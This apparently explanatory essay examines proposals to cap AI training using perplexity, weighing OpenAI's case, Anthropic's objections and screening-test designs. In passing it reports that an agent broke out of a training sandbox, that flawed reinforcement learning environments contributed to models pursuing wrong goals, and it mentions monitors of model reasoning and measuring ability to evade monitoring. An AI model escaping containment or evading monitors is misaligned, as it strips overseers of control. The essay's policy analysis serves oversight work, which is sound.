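Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, new abilities should appear as the model gets better at prediction.

Earlier research supports part of this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on other tasks if they had the same loss. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain point. But the models in the study all used the same training data, tokenization and model design, and companies differ on all three.

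Perplexity also covers dangers that nobody has written a test for, which a set of hacking and biology tests can't do. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70, doesn't know what they will be, and warns that companies may not be testing for them. The measure also doesn't depend on how much of the research AI does. As AI found more efficient training methods, companies could train more capable models within a limit on computing power, but the models' perplexity would reflect those improvements.

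The warning may be urgent, because Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one. The data come from 13 models and a small sample of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord and others worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

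Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI argues that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a training sandbox. Constantin also notes that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

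### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but found three faults with using it as the basis for a limit.

The first is that perplexity misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. oaoage gives these figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's index:

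| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was 12 points more capable. The same weakness appears over longer periods. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were released almost three years apart.

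The second fault is that a company could make its model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. A perplexity limit would give companies a reason to score badly, which is easier than inflating a score, the usual way to cheat on benchmarks. For example, a company could blend the model's predictions with 10% random guessing. Each correct token would lose up to a tenth of its probability, and log-perplexity would rise by up to 0.1, equivalent to about eight months of progress at the recent pace, while the original model remained intact. An inspector would probably notice this, but subtler changes to the training data or the test format would be harder to prove.

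Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights a related problem from the reply, that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

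Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16 and treats it as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If it splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although the prediction is equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this. The larger problem is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. A shared test would need text that no company had trained on, held by someone they all trusted.

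### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much the first objection matters. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026 and uses a perplexity measure that doesn't depend on how a model splits text. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. A limit on perplexity would therefore have missed about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%).

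Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. It might also be larger than this estimate if some of the open-weight models improved by learning from the outputs of closed models, since the limit would have slowed those closed models too. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

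The same study also supports Pachocki's view. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores, so perplexity is useful as a general measure.

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit based on perplexity alone. Pachocki, however, proposed limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", without specifying the other measurements. Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they take longer to measure and depend more on the developer's choices. Anthropic's index, for example, is built partly from internal benchmarks that nobody outside the company can check.

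OpenAI wants to limit how far AI exceeds human ability, but neither company has a way to measure this. Perplexity isn't a suitable measure, because research from 2022 found that people were already worse at predicting the next token than a small version of GPT-3, which was clearly not superhuman in general. The case for a limit also assumes that models become harder to oversee as their general ability grows, but oversight experiments suggest that whether this happens depends heavily on the kind of work.

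### Cheap tests that trigger expensive ones

A measure used in a rule has to be quick, cheap and hard to manipulate, because a company must apply it to every model and someone else must check the result. Judging risk requires a measure close to the harm, such as a human trial or a serious attempt to retrain the model for attacks, and few measures meet both sets of requirements. Perplexity is quick to compute but does not directly measure weapons capability, while a laboratory trial can take months and still leave a wide margin of error.

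One solution is to use the easier measure only to decide whether to run the more demanding one. Anthropic's fourfold rule worked this way, and the EU's reference-model test still does. The weakness is that a model missed by the first measure never gets the second test, so the first should be sensitive even if that means many false alarms.

Suppose developers train 20 models a year and two are dangerous. One screening test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and a second flags 70% and 20%. If the tests make their mistakes independently, requiring a full evaluation when either one goes off gives these averages:

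| Trigger | Full evaluations a year | Dangerous models missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| First test only | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| Either test | 8.4 | 0.12 |

Three more evaluations a year would cut the misses by 70%, but the benefit disappears if both tests miss the same thing. For example, perplexity and pretraining compute both miss what reinforcement learning adds. It would be better to pair perplexity with a short hacking test run after all training. A time limit like Anthropic's six months would catch some of what both tests missed.

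Perplexity works better in this role than as a limit. A company knows it before reinforcement learning begins, early enough to book evaluators and tighten security before the model can do much. The company would also be less tempted to cheat, because crossing the line would mean a few weeks of testing, while exceeding a limit could mean losing the whole model.
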